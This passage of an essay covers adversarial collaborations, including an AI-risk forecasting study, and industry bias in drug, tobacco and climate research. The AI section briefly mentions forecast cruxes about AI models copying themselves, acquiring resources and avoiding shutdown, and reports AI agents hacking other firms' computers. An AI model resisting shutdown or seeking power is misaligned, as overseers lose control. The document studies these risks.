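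Under the protocol, the two sides design a study together and try to name results that would change their minds at least somewhat. Each side says beforehand how it would interpret a result it didn't expect, and the arbiter writes this down so that nobody can misremember it. Both sides accept in advance that the first study will be inconclusive, and each may propose a follow-up. The arbiter controls the data and can publish with only one side if the other stops cooperating. If the sides still disagree at the end, each writes its own discussion, to a length fixed in advance.

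Kahneman later used the method on a claim of his own. He and the economist Angus Deaton had reported in 2010 that Americans' day-to-day happiness stopped rising with income at about $75,000 a year. Matthew Killingsworth, who used a phone app to ask more than 33,000 working adults how they felt at random moments, reported in 2021 that it kept rising well beyond that. With Mellers as the arbiter, Kahneman and Killingsworth reanalysed Killingsworth's data to test whether happiness levelled off only among unhappy people, which could explain both findings.

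They reported in 2023 that among the least happy fifth of people, happiness rose with income up to about $100,000 and then levelled off. For the rest it continued to rise, and among the happiest it rose faster at high incomes. Kahneman accepted that his original study had measured unhappiness, because its questions could hardly tell contented people from very happy ones. Killingsworth had missed the levelling-off by looking at averages. Both changed their minds even though they had public positions to defend.

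The Cogitate Consortium, a group of neuroscientists, had less success testing two theories of consciousness. Global neuronal workspace theory holds that people become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts it widely, and that the front of the brain plays an important role in this. Integrated information theory ties consciousness to how tightly connected a system is, and locates it mainly towards the back of the brain. Supporters of both theories agreed on predictions, and laboratories with no commitment to either showed images to 256 people while recording their brain activity in three ways.

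The results, published in *Nature* in 2025, contradicted predictions of both theories. Areas at the back of the brain did not stay synchronised for as long as integrated information theory predicted, and the front of the brain generally did not show the burst of activity that workspace theory predicted when an image disappeared. Supporters of both theories continued to hold them, arguing that the failed predictions were not decisive.

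Such arguments may be sincere. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness* describes a related problem in *INTREPID*, another adversarial collaboration on consciousness. Theories that explain different things seldom make predictions about the same experiment, so researchers looking for a test that covers them all may settle for one that is peripheral to each. If a theory fails that test, its supporters can remain almost as confident in it as before.

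Partial changes of mind seem to be typical. In Isch's survey of scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations, about 34% said that they or their opponents had changed their beliefs, 24% said they had not, and 41% gave more complicated answers, for example that each side had learned when its own theory held. People who agree to work with their opponents are probably more open-minded than most, so the method may change other experts' minds less often.

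### Eight weeks of argument about AI

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, tried adversarial collaboration on AI risk in April and May 2023. It was following up the 2022 forecasting tournament, in which AI experts and superforecasters barely changed each other's views, although they had incentives to share their best arguments (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*). Some readers thought the superforecasters had not properly encountered the case for worrying about AI, so the institute brought together a smaller group for longer.

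*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, gives the full account, and a version appeared in the journal *Risk Analysis* in 2025 as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*. The 22 participants forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant human extinction, or a collapse that kept the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years.

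The institute recruited 11 sceptics from the earlier tournament, nine of them superforecasters. All had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% and given good reasons. It also recruited 11 "concerned" participants whom it expected to put the chance of catastrophe above 10%. These were mostly AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew a lot about AI, and the institute began its search for them with recommendations from Open Philanthropy staff.

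Open Philanthropy also paid for the study, and it had a stake in the result as a major funder of work on AI risk. The sceptics prepared by reading a series of essays by its co-founder, Holden Karnofsky, and other material its staff recommended. Most also attended question-and-answer sessions with experts on AI risk from Open Philanthropy, DeepMind and a British government agency. If these arrangements favoured either side, they favoured the concerned side, which had an unusually good chance to make its case.

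Participants discussed their forecasts on a private forum. Every two weeks, each also had a video call with a member of the other group, in which both had to summarise the other's view and then look for cruxes. A crux was a question whose answer would change someone's forecast for 2100, and usually one that events would settle by 2030. The institute paid participants by the hour, whatever they forecast.

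| | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Median hours spent | 80 | 31 |
| Median forecast before | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median forecast after | 0.12% | 20% |
| Range of forecasts after | 0.0001% to 2% | 2.4% to 55% |

The most worried sceptic was still less worried than the least worried member of the concerned group. Six of the concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them, but three of the six did so because governments and the public seemed to be taking AI more seriously after the release of GPT-4, not because of the sceptics' arguments. Among the sceptics, about as many lowered their forecasts as raised them. One sceptic acted almost purely out of deference, doubling a forecast to 0.02% because most other people's were higher, but this made almost no difference.

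Misunderstanding doesn't seem to be the main explanation. In a survey at the end, each group listed the other's best arguments, and the lists mostly matched what the other side had said for itself. A reader commenting on the institute's summary pointed out one important omission. The sceptics' list left out the concerned group's argument that many things would have to go right for humanity to survive. The sceptics' leading argument was that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out. Each group treated the outcome it expected as the default and asked the other to prove otherwise.

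### What would have changed their minds

Participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes and made forecasts on the most promising. The best one for bringing the groups' views together was whether METR or a similar evaluator would conclude by 2030 that leading AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down in the real world.

Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate the crux's effect with a sceptic they call Blake and a concerned participant they call Yael. Blake put the chance of catastrophe at 0.2% and Yael at 22.9%. If METR found these abilities, Yael would go up to 30.5% and Blake to only 0.22%, which would widen the gap. If METR hadn't found them by 2030, Yael would go down to 19.4%, and the gap would narrow. Both thought METR probably wouldn't find them. Averaged over the two outcomes, the gap would shrink by about one percentage point, or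 roughly 5%.

A small figure was partly inevitable. Someone who puts the chance of a catastrophe at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of later raising that estimate to 1%, because 10% of 1% is already 0.1%. So a sceptic with a low forecast must also think that alarming evidence is unlikely to turn up.

But a wide disagreement can depend on one near-term event. Rosenberg and colleagues imagine two people, Alice and Bob, who put the chance of extinction at 1% and 40%. They agree that extinction is very likely if AI causes explosive economic growth by 2030 and very unlikely if it doesn't. They disagree only about whether the growth will happen, so by 2030 they would agree almost completely. The real participants disagreed about how such growth would affect the risk. When the institute asked about explosive growth by 2070, ten of the 22 thought it would make catastrophe more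 likely and eight thought less likely, and each group included both opinions.

The groups also disagreed about whom to trust. The next table gives each group's median forecast of catastrophe if certain other people had or hadn't changed their minds by 2030.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned, if it happens | Concerned, if not | Sceptics, if it happens | Sceptics, if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three of five named AI safety researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 6% | 32% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
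| The median superforecaster puts the risk at 5% or more | 28% | 17% | 1% | 0.02% |

Participants spent only about ten minutes on each of these forecasts, so the exact figures don't mean much. But the concerned group would be greatly reassured if leading safety researchers stopped worrying, while the typical sceptic would not react. The sceptics' most informative question was whether superforecasters would start to worry. Each group was willing to defer mainly to people who reasoned as it did. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants probably treated a change of mind as a sign that new evidence had appeared, rather than as something to copy.

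The groups disagreed less over a longer period, when the institute asked about a wider set of bad outcomes from AI, including extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and a fall in typical well-being to below 4 out of 10.

| Period | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At any time in the next thousand years | 40% | 30% |

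The columns don't add up exactly because the figures are medians of separate answers. Much of the disagreement was about timing. Both groups thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform humans at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. But the concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, compared with 2450 for the sceptics. Although the totals are similar, the concerned group's median probability of AI deliberately causing extinction by 2100 was 12%, and the sceptics' was 0.02%.

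Even so, the word "sceptic" is misleading. One member of that group wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk". A legislator who heard only that superforecasters put the risk of catastrophe at around 0.1% would not guess that they also saw a 30% chance of AI eventually doing terrible harm.

### The questions that events have begun to answer

One of the institute's questions for 2030 was whether an AI system would be responsible for solving an open problem from David Hilbert's 1900 list, an open Millennium Prize problem, or the Collatz conjecture. The Riemann hypothesis is on both lists, and a proof produced with AI settled it in November 2026. Under the institute's rules, a panel still has to decide whether the AI supplied the key steps, but the answer looks like yes.

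The sceptics had put the chance of this at 20% and the concerned group at 10%, so the sceptics were less surprised by AI's progress in mathematics. Neither group had thought it mattered much to the risk. The concerned group's median forecast of catastrophe was 20% if it happened and about 24% if it didn't, while the sceptics' was 0.12% if it happened and 0.10% if it didn't. A listener therefore had little reason to expect a mathematical breakthrough to settle the argument about AI risk.

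Questions about AI behaviour are harder to settle. One question was whether developers would try to disable an expensive AI system after it sought power, which includes hacking on its own initiative. AI agents broke into other firms' computers in 2026, but LeCun thinks they were doing what their makers had asked. Someone who agrees with him could accept every detail of the incidents and still deny that the agents had sought power. An adversarial collaboration is supposed to prevent this by making both sides commit to an interpretation beforehand, but ten-minute forecasts on a one-sentence question did not secure that commitment.

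### Stakes or worldviews

The simplest explanation for why the two sides didn't converge is that both had too much to lose. A commenter on the institute's summary thought this applied mostly to the concerned group, because AI safety researchers are among the most important people in history if they are right, whereas a superforecaster could move from 0.1% to 2% without losing much. That seems fair about the researchers, but it underrates the superforecasters' stake. Their reputation comes from habits such as starting with how often similar things have happened before, and by moving they would admit that those habits had failed on the biggest question anyone had asked them.

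Some features of the study count against stakes as the main cause. The published account doesn't name participants, so they could have changed their minds with little harm to their public reputations. The sceptics' forecasts for later centuries are also hard to explain if they were determined to dismiss AI. The concerned group's forecasts are less telling, because people might place nearly all the danger before 2100 if they sincerely expected AI to take over by 2045 or if they needed donors to act soon.

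Rosenberg and colleagues attribute more of the disagreement to what they call worldviews. The sceptics distrusted long chains of theoretical argument and expected the world to change slowly. The concerned group thought past rates were a poor guide to something unprecedented, and pointed out that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been fatal for others. These differences would probably persist even if nobody had money or reputation at stake.

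I am inclined to think that worldviews explain more of the gap, but this study can't show that, because the groups differed in both their stakes and their habits of reasoning. A better test would compare people who have the same stake but reason differently, such as safety researchers who rely on theory and those who rely on experiments. Worldviews and stakes may not be fully separable, since people who find theoretical arguments about AI convincing are more likely to take jobs in AI safety.

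The participants still disagreed after 80 hours of reading and discussion, which gives a non-expert reason to doubt that a few more debates would settle the matter, and reason not to assume that people on either side are lying. The most useful product of the exercise is the list of cruxes, which shows what each side thinks would count as evidence against its own view. A voter can watch for those events without understanding the technical arguments.

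Someone also has to hold the experts to what they said. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) proposes that opposing schools of thought bet their reputations on divisive questions, on terms they negotiate, and that scorecards give them a reason to honour the bets. Philip Tetlock, a pioneer of research on superforecasters, also worked on the AI study. These bets would give experts a status stake in being right instead of in being believed. They can't directly test the forecasts for 2100, and Rosenberg and colleagues leave open how far to trust the side that does better by 2030 about the rest of the century.

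## How interests distorted expert claims in medicine, tobacco and climate science

In medicine, tobacco and climate science, experts with a stake made their claims long enough ago for outsiders to compare them with regulators' files, companies' internal papers and later events. Outsiders can therefore sometimes work out how often the claims were false. Most forecasts about AI have not yet come due, so nobody can measure how much the forecasters' interests have distorted them.

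Interests distorted expert claims much more in some cases than in others. About three in ten antidepressant trials that had failed to show a benefit appeared in journals as successes. More than nine in ten reviews of passive smoking by authors with ties to the tobacco industry denied that it was harmful.

### Company money and drug studies

Goldman's comparison of company-funded and nonprofit-funded studies of cancer drugs comes from Friedberg and colleagues (1999), in *Evaluation of Conflict of Interest in Economic Analyses of New Drugs Used in Oncology*. Of the company-funded studies, 1 in 20 (5%) reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 9 in 24 (38%) of the nonprofit-funded ones. The studies were economic analyses, which estimate whether a drug is worth its price, rather than trials of whether it works. An economic analyst has to assume how long a benefit lasts after the trial ends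 and what a relapse costs, and a sponsor's hopes can influence each assumption. Two years later, several of the same researchers compared company and nonprofit analyses of six new cancer drugs and softened their conclusions about costs.

A much larger comparison suggests that the bias is real but smaller than those percentages imply. Xie and Zhou (2022) looked at 5,877 analyses of treatments that cost more and worked better than the alternative. Such analyses usually report the price of one additional year of healthy life, and that price was 33% lower in the industry-sponsored studies. If independent analysts estimated it at $60,000 for a drug, a company's analysts would on average estimate it at about $40,000. An insurer that pays up to $50,000 would reject the drug on the first estimate and cover it on the second. A moderate difference in estimates can therefore produce a very large difference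 in verdicts, which may be why Friedberg's gap looks so large. Selection could also explain part of the 33%.

Clinical trials leave less room for judgement, but their reported results still differ by sponsor. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 Cochrane review by Andreas Lundh, Lisa Bero and colleagues, combined 75 papers comparing industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report that the treatment worked and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. At the first ratio, if half of the independent trials of a drug reported that it worked, about 64% of the company's trials would. The evidence on side effects was too limited to show a difference.

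Newer figures look worse, but they are harder to interpret. According to *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, 364 of 409 industry-sponsored trials (89%) had results that favoured the sponsor. The share was 92% when industry paid the full cost and 80% when it paid part. But companies tend to run large trials only on drugs that did well in small ones, and doctors are more likely to cite successful trials. The 89% therefore reflects both bias and sensible choices about what to test, and we can't tell from the count how much is due to each.

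### What became of 74 antidepressant trials

To separate bias from good judgement, a researcher needs a list of every trial, including those that went badly. The FDA has such a list because a company that wants approval for a drug must register every trial it intends to rely on, state beforehand how it will analyse the results, and hand over the raw data. Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008), in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, compared the FDA's files on 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, involving 12,564 patients, with what journals had published about them.

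The FDA judged 38 of the trials positive, and journals published 37 of them. It judged the other 36 negative or questionable. Of those, 22 were never published, 11 were published in a way that made them look positive, and only 3 were published with results that matched the FDA's judgment. A doctor who read every published trial would have seen positive results in 48 of 51, or 94%, while the FDA judged only 51% of all 74 trials positive.

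These counts give the false-alarm rate, which listeners usually have to guess. A successful trial had a 97% chance of being published as a success, compared with 31% for an unsuccessful one. Successful trials were therefore about three times as likely as failed ones to appear as successes. A doctor who knew that half of all trials succeed should have put the chance that a given published success was real at 77%. A published success was useful evidence, but much weaker than a reader of a respected journal would assume.

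Non-publication was even more informative, since 22 of the 23 trials that companies did not publish had not been positive. A sceptical reader who treated every missing trial as a failure, as the reader in a persuasion game does, would nearly always have been right. But doctors had no list of the trials, so they didn't know that any were missing.

The journals also exaggerated how well the drugs worked. Researchers measure an antidepressant's benefit as the gap between the drug and placebo groups, in units of the ordinary spread between patients. The gap was 0.41 in the published trials and 0.31 in the FDA's complete set, so the literature overstated the benefit by about a third. It did so for all 12 drugs, by between 11% and 69%. Throwing out the companies' evidence altogether would still have meant missing a real effect, whereas reducing the published figure by a quarter would have been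 about right.

Turner and colleagues could not tell who kept disappointing results from being published. Companies and authors may have declined to submit them, or journals may have rejected them. An editor who prefers striking results also has a stake, but a different one from the company's.

*The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy* follows 105 trials, the same 74 plus 31 more, through each stage at which a failed trial could be left out or made to look better.

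| Stage | Trials that look positive | Trials that look negative or questionable | Share that look negative or questionable |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the FDA's files | 53 | 52 | 50% |
| After some trials go unpublished | 52 | 25 | 32% |
| After authors drop or switch outcomes | 62 | 15 | 19% |
| After authors put a positive gloss on the abstract | 67 | 10 | 13% |

The largest loss of evidence comes from trials that are never published in a journal. Readers can detect spin in an abstract by comparing it with the results, but they need the trial's original plan to detect a switched outcome and the FDA's list of trials to detect a missing one.

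### Why careful readers miss it

A company can influence a trial's result before the first patient enrols by choosing what to compare its drug with. It can test the drug against a placebo when doctors want to know whether it beats the existing treatment, or against a rival drug at a dose too low to work well. In *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine*, Heres and colleagues (2006) examined trials that compared newer antipsychotic drugs with each other. About 90% of the company-sponsored trials favoured the sponsor's drug, although the drugs can't all be better than each other.

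Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, controlled for the choice of comparison drug by comparing trials of the same drugs with different funders. In an example given by ScienceBlog, Effexor outperformed Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials funded solely by Wyeth, Effexor's maker, but in only one of the three with other funding. With so few trials, a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in eight, so this pair alone is weak evidence. But Oostrom found the same pattern across a larger set of psychiatric drugs, with each drug looking substantially better when its maker funded the trial. Trial length, doses and patient characteristics explained little of the difference, while publication bias explained a good deal. In this literature at least, companies seem to have gained more by leaving out bad results than by designing trials to favor their drugs.

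Authors can also draw conclusions that go beyond their data. Cochrane's reviewers found that results and conclusions agreed 0.83 times as often in industry-sponsored studies as in others. Doctors who read only a paper's conclusions can therefore be misled about what the study found.

Ordinary quality checks catch very little of this. Reviewers usually ask whether the researchers assigned patients to treatments at random, concealed the assignment, kept patients and doctors from knowing who got which treatment (blinding), followed everyone up, and reported all their outcomes. Industry-sponsored studies did as well as others on these questions, and better on blinding. The questions cover how researchers ran a trial, but not whether it was the right trial to run or how many others the company ran. Reviewers can in principle catch a switched outcome, but only if they have the original plan. According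 to Medical Xpress (2017), Bero was concerned that no standard tool counted industry sponsorship as a risk of bias.

Bias doesn't always favour the sponsor. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies*, a meta-analysis of animal experiments on the cholesterol-lowering drugs, found larger benefits in studies without industry money. The industry-sponsored papers still reached favourable conclusions more often (18 of 19, compared with 21 of 28), though that difference could be due to chance. A plausible reason for the larger benefits is that academics need results that journals will print, while a company testing a drug in animals needs to know whether it works before spending a fortune on it. Bero, who has spent much of her career documenting industry bias, was also an author of this study, so its unflattering result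 for academics deserves more credit than it would if it came from a drug company.

### Naming the outcome in advance

If distortion comes mainly from missing trials and switched outcomes, requiring researchers to declare their plans beforehand should prevent most of it. In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, Kaplan and Irvin (2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI), a US government agency. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published later.

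None of the earlier trials were registered in advance on ClinicalTrials.gov, a public register, while all of the later ones were. Registration makes researchers name their main outcome before they see the results. If a drug does nothing, researchers who measure ten independent outcomes and choose the best one afterwards have a 22% chance of finding at least one significant result in its favour, compared with 2.5% if they name the outcome first. Among the 25 registered trials, 12 showed a significant benefit on some cardiovascular outcome other than the main one. If the researchers had been free to present those as their main results, the success rate might have looked much as it did before 2000.

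Companies contributed money or medicines to 23 of the 25 later trials. In every paper that included a disclosure section, at least one author had a financial consulting relationship with industry. Nearly all of these trials still reported no benefit. So people with a stake did publish disappointing results once they had publicly committed to a question, which supports fixing the procedure rather than excluding people with a stake.

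Kaplan and Irvin avoid claiming that registration caused the change. They ruled out some other explanations, such as a switch from placebos to tougher comparisons (60% of the earlier trials and 64% of the later ones used a placebo). But ordinary heart care had improved, leaving less for a new treatment to add, and the agency had become more involved in running its trials. Because there were only 55 trials and several things changed at about the same time, the size of registration's effect is unknown.

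Decker and Ottaviani's *Preregistration and Credibility of Clinical Trials* (2023) examined how close drug trial results came to the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. Among trials that had not been registered in advance, the number of results jumped just past the threshold. Drug effects alone would not produce such a jump, so researchers were probably adjusting their analyses or withholding results that narrowly missed significance.

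Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, repeated the earlier analysis on 30 trials of four antidepressants approved between 2008 and 2013. The FDA had again judged half of them positive. Journals reported 7 of the 15 other trials faithfully, or 47%, compared with 11% for the older drugs. Six went unpublished. The last two were pooled, analyzed with a different method of handling patients who had dropped out, and published as a success. The share of trials not judged positive that were published as successes therefore fell from 31% to 13%. The overstatement of benefit halved, from 0.10 to 0.05, and disappeared when Turner and colleagues counted only the doses that the FDA had clearly approved.

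Fifteen trials are too few to estimate a rate precisely, and new laws, lawsuits and bad publicity all came in the same period. Enforcement has also been weak. By the time of the 2022 paper, companies and universities had run up more than $5 billion in fines for failing to report results on time, and the US government had not collected them.

### Tobacco's reviewers

Drug companies mostly wanted approval for products that worked to some degree, whereas tobacco companies wanted the public to doubt something true. In 1954 the heads of the largest American tobacco firms and the public relations executive John W. Hill founded the Tobacco Industry Research Committee. *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature* recounts that Hill persuaded them to fund science rather than shun it, because research could be used to keep sceptics' views in public debate. A chapter published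 by the European Environment Agency describes the companies using the same methods from the early 1950s to the 1990s. They funded research that supported them, attacked research that didn't, tried to change scientific standards, and took their own reading of the risks directly to the press and policymakers.

In *Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions*, Barnes and Bero (1998) examined 106 reviews, 39 of which (37%) concluded that passive smoking was not harmful. Of the 31 reviews by authors with ties to the tobacco industry, 29 (94%) reached that conclusion, compared with 10 of the other 75 (13%). When Barnes and Bero considered these ties together with each article's quality, topic, year and peer-review status, only the ties predicted the conclusion.

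Health authorities have since established that passive smoking causes disease, so we can judge how much weight those reviews deserved. An author with tobacco ties had a 94% chance of denying the harm when it was real. The chance of a denial if there had been no harm can't have exceeded 100%, so the likelihood ratio in favour of harmlessness was at most 1.07. A reader who initially gave harmlessness a 50% chance should have raised that to no more than 52%. A denial from an author without ties could have had a ratio of up to 7.5, which would have taken the same reader to 88%.

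Discounting the authors with industry ties has the same effect here as excluding them, because their testimony carried almost no information. Someone who took all 106 reviews at face value would have thought that more than a third of experts were unconvinced, but among reviews by authors without such ties, the share was about one in eight.

None of this shows that money changed anyone's mind, since the companies could have hired people who already doubted the evidence. Internal documents, among some 40 million pages that lawsuits forced the tobacco industry to release, show how a company influenced one review. *Changing conclusions on secondhand smoke in a sudden infant death syndrome review* (2005) uses them to trace a review of the causes of cot death that Philip Morris commissioned from a consultant, Frank Sullivan, in 1997. Sullivan's first draft concluded that smoking around a baby after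 birth was an independent risk factor, as was smoking during pregnancy. Company scientists sent comments and met him. The published version called the effect of smoke after birth "less well established".

To support the new conclusion, the final version cited an earlier review, which Philip Morris had also funded and no other paper had cited. The citation repeated an opinion from a source with the same stake, so it should have added no weight. The article disclosed that Philip Morris had paid for it, but not that company executives had commented on the draft. A reader who relied on the disclosure would not have known that the author had first written the opposite. By 2004 other medical papers had cited the article at least 19 times.

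### What ExxonMobil's scientists knew

The tobacco industry's consultants could have been sincere. The oil company ExxonMobil is a clearer case of an employer telling the public something different from what its experts knew, because its scientists wrote down numerical predictions.

Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023), in *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, compared the forecasts of global temperature in the company's internal documents and its scientists' journal articles from 1977 to 2003 with the temperatures that followed. Between 63% and 83% of the forecasts were accurate, depending on the method of comparison. On average, the company's scientists expected warming of 0.20 ± 0.04°C per decade, which is about what happened, and they were at least as accurate as independent researchers of the time. They also correctly rejected the idea of a coming ice age, and predicted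 that human-caused warming would first become detectable around 2000.

In public, Exxon emphasised doubt. In 1999 its chief executive, Lee Raymond, dismissed climate projections as based on unproven models or speculation, while his own scientists' projections were proving accurate.

ExxonMobil denies misleading anyone and accuses its critics of choosing documents selectively. It has a point in one respect, since its scientists published many of their results in ordinary journals. The critics have stakes too. Naomi Oreskes is known for a book about industries that manufacture doubt, and the Rockefeller Family Fund, which has supported campaigns against ExxonMobil, helped pay for her and Supran's earlier work on the company. But the 2023 comparison rests on predictions with known dates and a temperature record that neither side controls, so a reader doesn't need to trust its authors much.

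The same company, with the same financial stake, produced accurate forecasts but misled the public in its advertisements. An oil company deciding where to build pipelines loses money if its scientists are wrong about the climate, just as a drug company does if it relies on a false result in rats. A listener therefore learns more from what an interested expert tells people who would be harmed by a mistake, such as engineers, insurers or the firm's own planners, than from the expert's public speeches. Several leaders of AI companies, unlike those of tobacco and oil companies, publicly raise the alarm about their own products, but comparing their private and public statements is just as useful.

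### The charge that climate scientists exaggerate for grants

Critics of climate science make the same argument against climate researchers. They say that researchers who study a threat get money because people believe in it, so the evidence of dangerous warming is no more trustworthy than a tobacco review. Goldman's remark about research communities that compete for funds makes this charge somewhat plausible, and the charge deserves the same kind of test as the one against industry.

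The physicist Richard Muller, of the University of California, Berkeley, doubted the thermometer records. Many weather stations stood in growing cities, which are warmer than the countryside, and researchers had adjusted the readings. In 2010 he started the Berkeley Earth project to work out the temperature of the world's land from scratch. The Charles G. Koch Charitable Foundation, whose founder made his fortune partly in oil, gave $150,000, about a quarter of the initial funding. The team had both the motive and the means to find out whether climate scientists had been inflating the record.

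The Berkeley Earth project used data from nearly 40,000 stations, more than five times as many as the main earlier records. In 2011 the team reported that the land had warmed by about 0.9°C since the 1950s, almost exactly what the established groups had found, and that where stations were sited made little difference. In 2012 the project's leader, Richard Muller, wrote in *The New York Times* that humans were almost entirely the cause.

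This counts for much more than another paper from the established groups would have, because it was a statement against interest. However, Muller's conversion made him famous, so it wasn't entirely against his interest. The team also studied past temperatures, and addressed the cause of the warming only through a fairly simple statistical comparison. Judith Curry, a climatologist on the team, rejected Muller's claim about the cause. But the team released its data and methods, so others can check the work without judging Muller's motives.

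Before Berkeley Earth released its results, the blogger Anthony Watts wrote that he would accept whatever it found, even if it proved him wrong. When the results came out, he objected that they covered the wrong period and had not yet passed peer review. Supporters of the two theories of consciousness reacted similarly to their failed predictions.

If climate scientists exaggerated warming to win grants, their forecasts should also have run too hot. Hausfather and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the performance of past climate model projections*, checked 17 projections made between 1970 and 2007. Ten matched the warming that followed, and 14 did once they allowed for the amounts of greenhouse gas and other influences that the modellers had to guess in advance. Some of the few misses were too high and others too low, which doesn't fit the charge. Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013) argued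 that climate scientists tend to err towards caution, because a false alarm would damage their reputation more than an understatement. Concern for reputation can therefore counteract a financial incentive to exaggerate.

The US Energy Department revived the dispute in July 2025 when it published *A Critical Review of Impacts of Greenhouse Gas Emissions on the U.S. Climate*. Energy Secretary Chris Wright, who had run a company that fracks for oil and gas, chose its five authors, including Curry, all known as critics of mainstream climate science. On the same day, the Environmental Protection Agency proposed to revoke its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger health, the legal basis for much of American climate regulation.

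The five authors accepted that carbon dioxide warms the planet, but argued that the warming would probably do less economic damage than most people think and that models exaggerate it. Within weeks, more than 85 scientists published a reply of over 400 pages. The number of experts on each side is weak evidence, since Wright picked the five for their views and the others came forward because they disagreed. Complaints that a patient non-expert can check are more useful. Zeke Hausfather, who works with Berkeley Earth, complained that the report had used a single figure from the supplementary material of his paper on past projections to suggest that models predict too much warming, when the paper as a whole showed that they had performed well. The paper's abstract supports his reading. Other scientists made similar complaints about how the report used their work.

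In September the National Academies concluded that the 2009 finding was accurate and that the evidence had since grown stronger. Environmental groups sued over how Wright had assembled the panel, and the department disbanded it. In January 2026 a federal judge ruled that the department had violated the law on advisory committees, the same law that Judge Murphy later found Kennedy had broken.

The charge against climate scientists failed two good tests, one of the temperature record and one of past forecasts. Those results are not evidence about every claim in the field. Estimates of economic damage, for example, depend on assumptions nearly as loose as those in an economic analysis of a cancer drug, and it was reasonable for the Energy Department's authors to challenge them. But the people who made the charge have been much less willing than the people they accused to let others test their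 reasoning.

### The defence of industry's experts

The cardiologist Lisa Rosenbaum defended doctors' ties to industry in three articles in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2015. She argued that a few notorious scandals had shaped people's view of all such ties, and that critics had relied on moral disgust instead of evidence about whether the ties harm patients. In her view, companies turn discoveries into drugs and need doctors who understand the disease, and if medicine treats every tie as shameful, talented people will avoid the work or leave the committees that need them. She also made the familiar point that ambition and loyalty to a theory can distort judgement as money does.

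There is also evidence that suspicion can be indiscriminate. Kesselheim and colleagues (2012) gave 269 doctors summaries of invented trials, varying how rigorous each trial was and who had paid for it. The doctors' odds of being willing to prescribe a drug were about half as high when a company had funded the trial as when the government had, and they discounted rigorous trials as well as weak ones. This caution harms patients who need a drug that a company has tested well.

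Three former editors and writers of the same journal, Robert Steinbrook, Jerome Kassirer and Marcia Angell, replied in the *BMJ* that Rosenbaum had put the burden of proof on the wrong side. They argued that patients and readers shouldn't have to show that a conflict of interest did harm before anyone tries to avoid it.

Rosenbaum is right that companies often run trials well and that the average distortion is moderate. Someone who knows only that a company funded a trial should still lower their confidence somewhat, though the doctors in Kesselheim's experiment probably lowered theirs too much for the best trials. Her argument is much weaker for reviews, editorials and expert opinion, in which the author chooses what to include and the reader can't see what is missing, with the tobacco reviews as the extreme case. A stake seems to do the least damage where set procedures limit the expert's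 choices, and the most where the public hears only the expert's summary.

### Getting at the evidence

Registration reveals a missing trial only if someone outside the company keeps the list. Readers also need the data, because a registered trial can still be reported misleadingly. In 2001 researchers funded by the maker of paroxetine, an antidepressant, reported that it was effective and generally well tolerated in a trial of 275 adolescents, known as Study 329. *Restoring Study 329* (Le Noury et al., 2015) reanalysed the individual patients' records according to the original plan. It found that paroxetine had done no better than placebo and had caused more serious harm, including suicidal thoughts and behaviour.

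Some of the people who did the reanalysis had worked as paid experts for plaintiffs suing drug companies, so they had a stake in the opposite direction. They also published the data, so a defender of the drug could have checked their work for errors. Such openness is still rare. Data were available to others for only 5 of the 409 most-cited industry trials from 2019 to 2022.

The internal documents that exposed the tobacco companies became public only because the companies lost or settled lawsuits, decades after the harm began. Few other industries have had to release anything like 40 million pages. Forced disclosure is the least dependable of the remedies because it comes after the damage and only when a court or a whistleblower intervenes. A law protecting employees who report what their company's own scientists believe could bring some of that evidence out sooner.

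Independent replication was quickest where the evidence was already public. Muller used a small team, about $600,000 and more than a century of government weather records to settle, within two years, a question that critics had raised doubts about for much longer. A drug that is on sale is nearly as easy to test again. An unreleased AI model is much harder for outsiders to test, and a company that reports only some of its own safety tests is like a drug maker in the 1990s that published only some of its trials.

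## Whether AI companies gain or lose by warning of catastrophe

Tobacco and oil companies had an obvious interest in saying their products did little harm. It is much less obvious what an AI company gains or loses by saying its product might kill everyone. How much weight the warning deserves depends largely on the answer, because a warning that goes against the speaker's interests is much stronger evidence than one that serves them.

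### The warnings from September to December 2026

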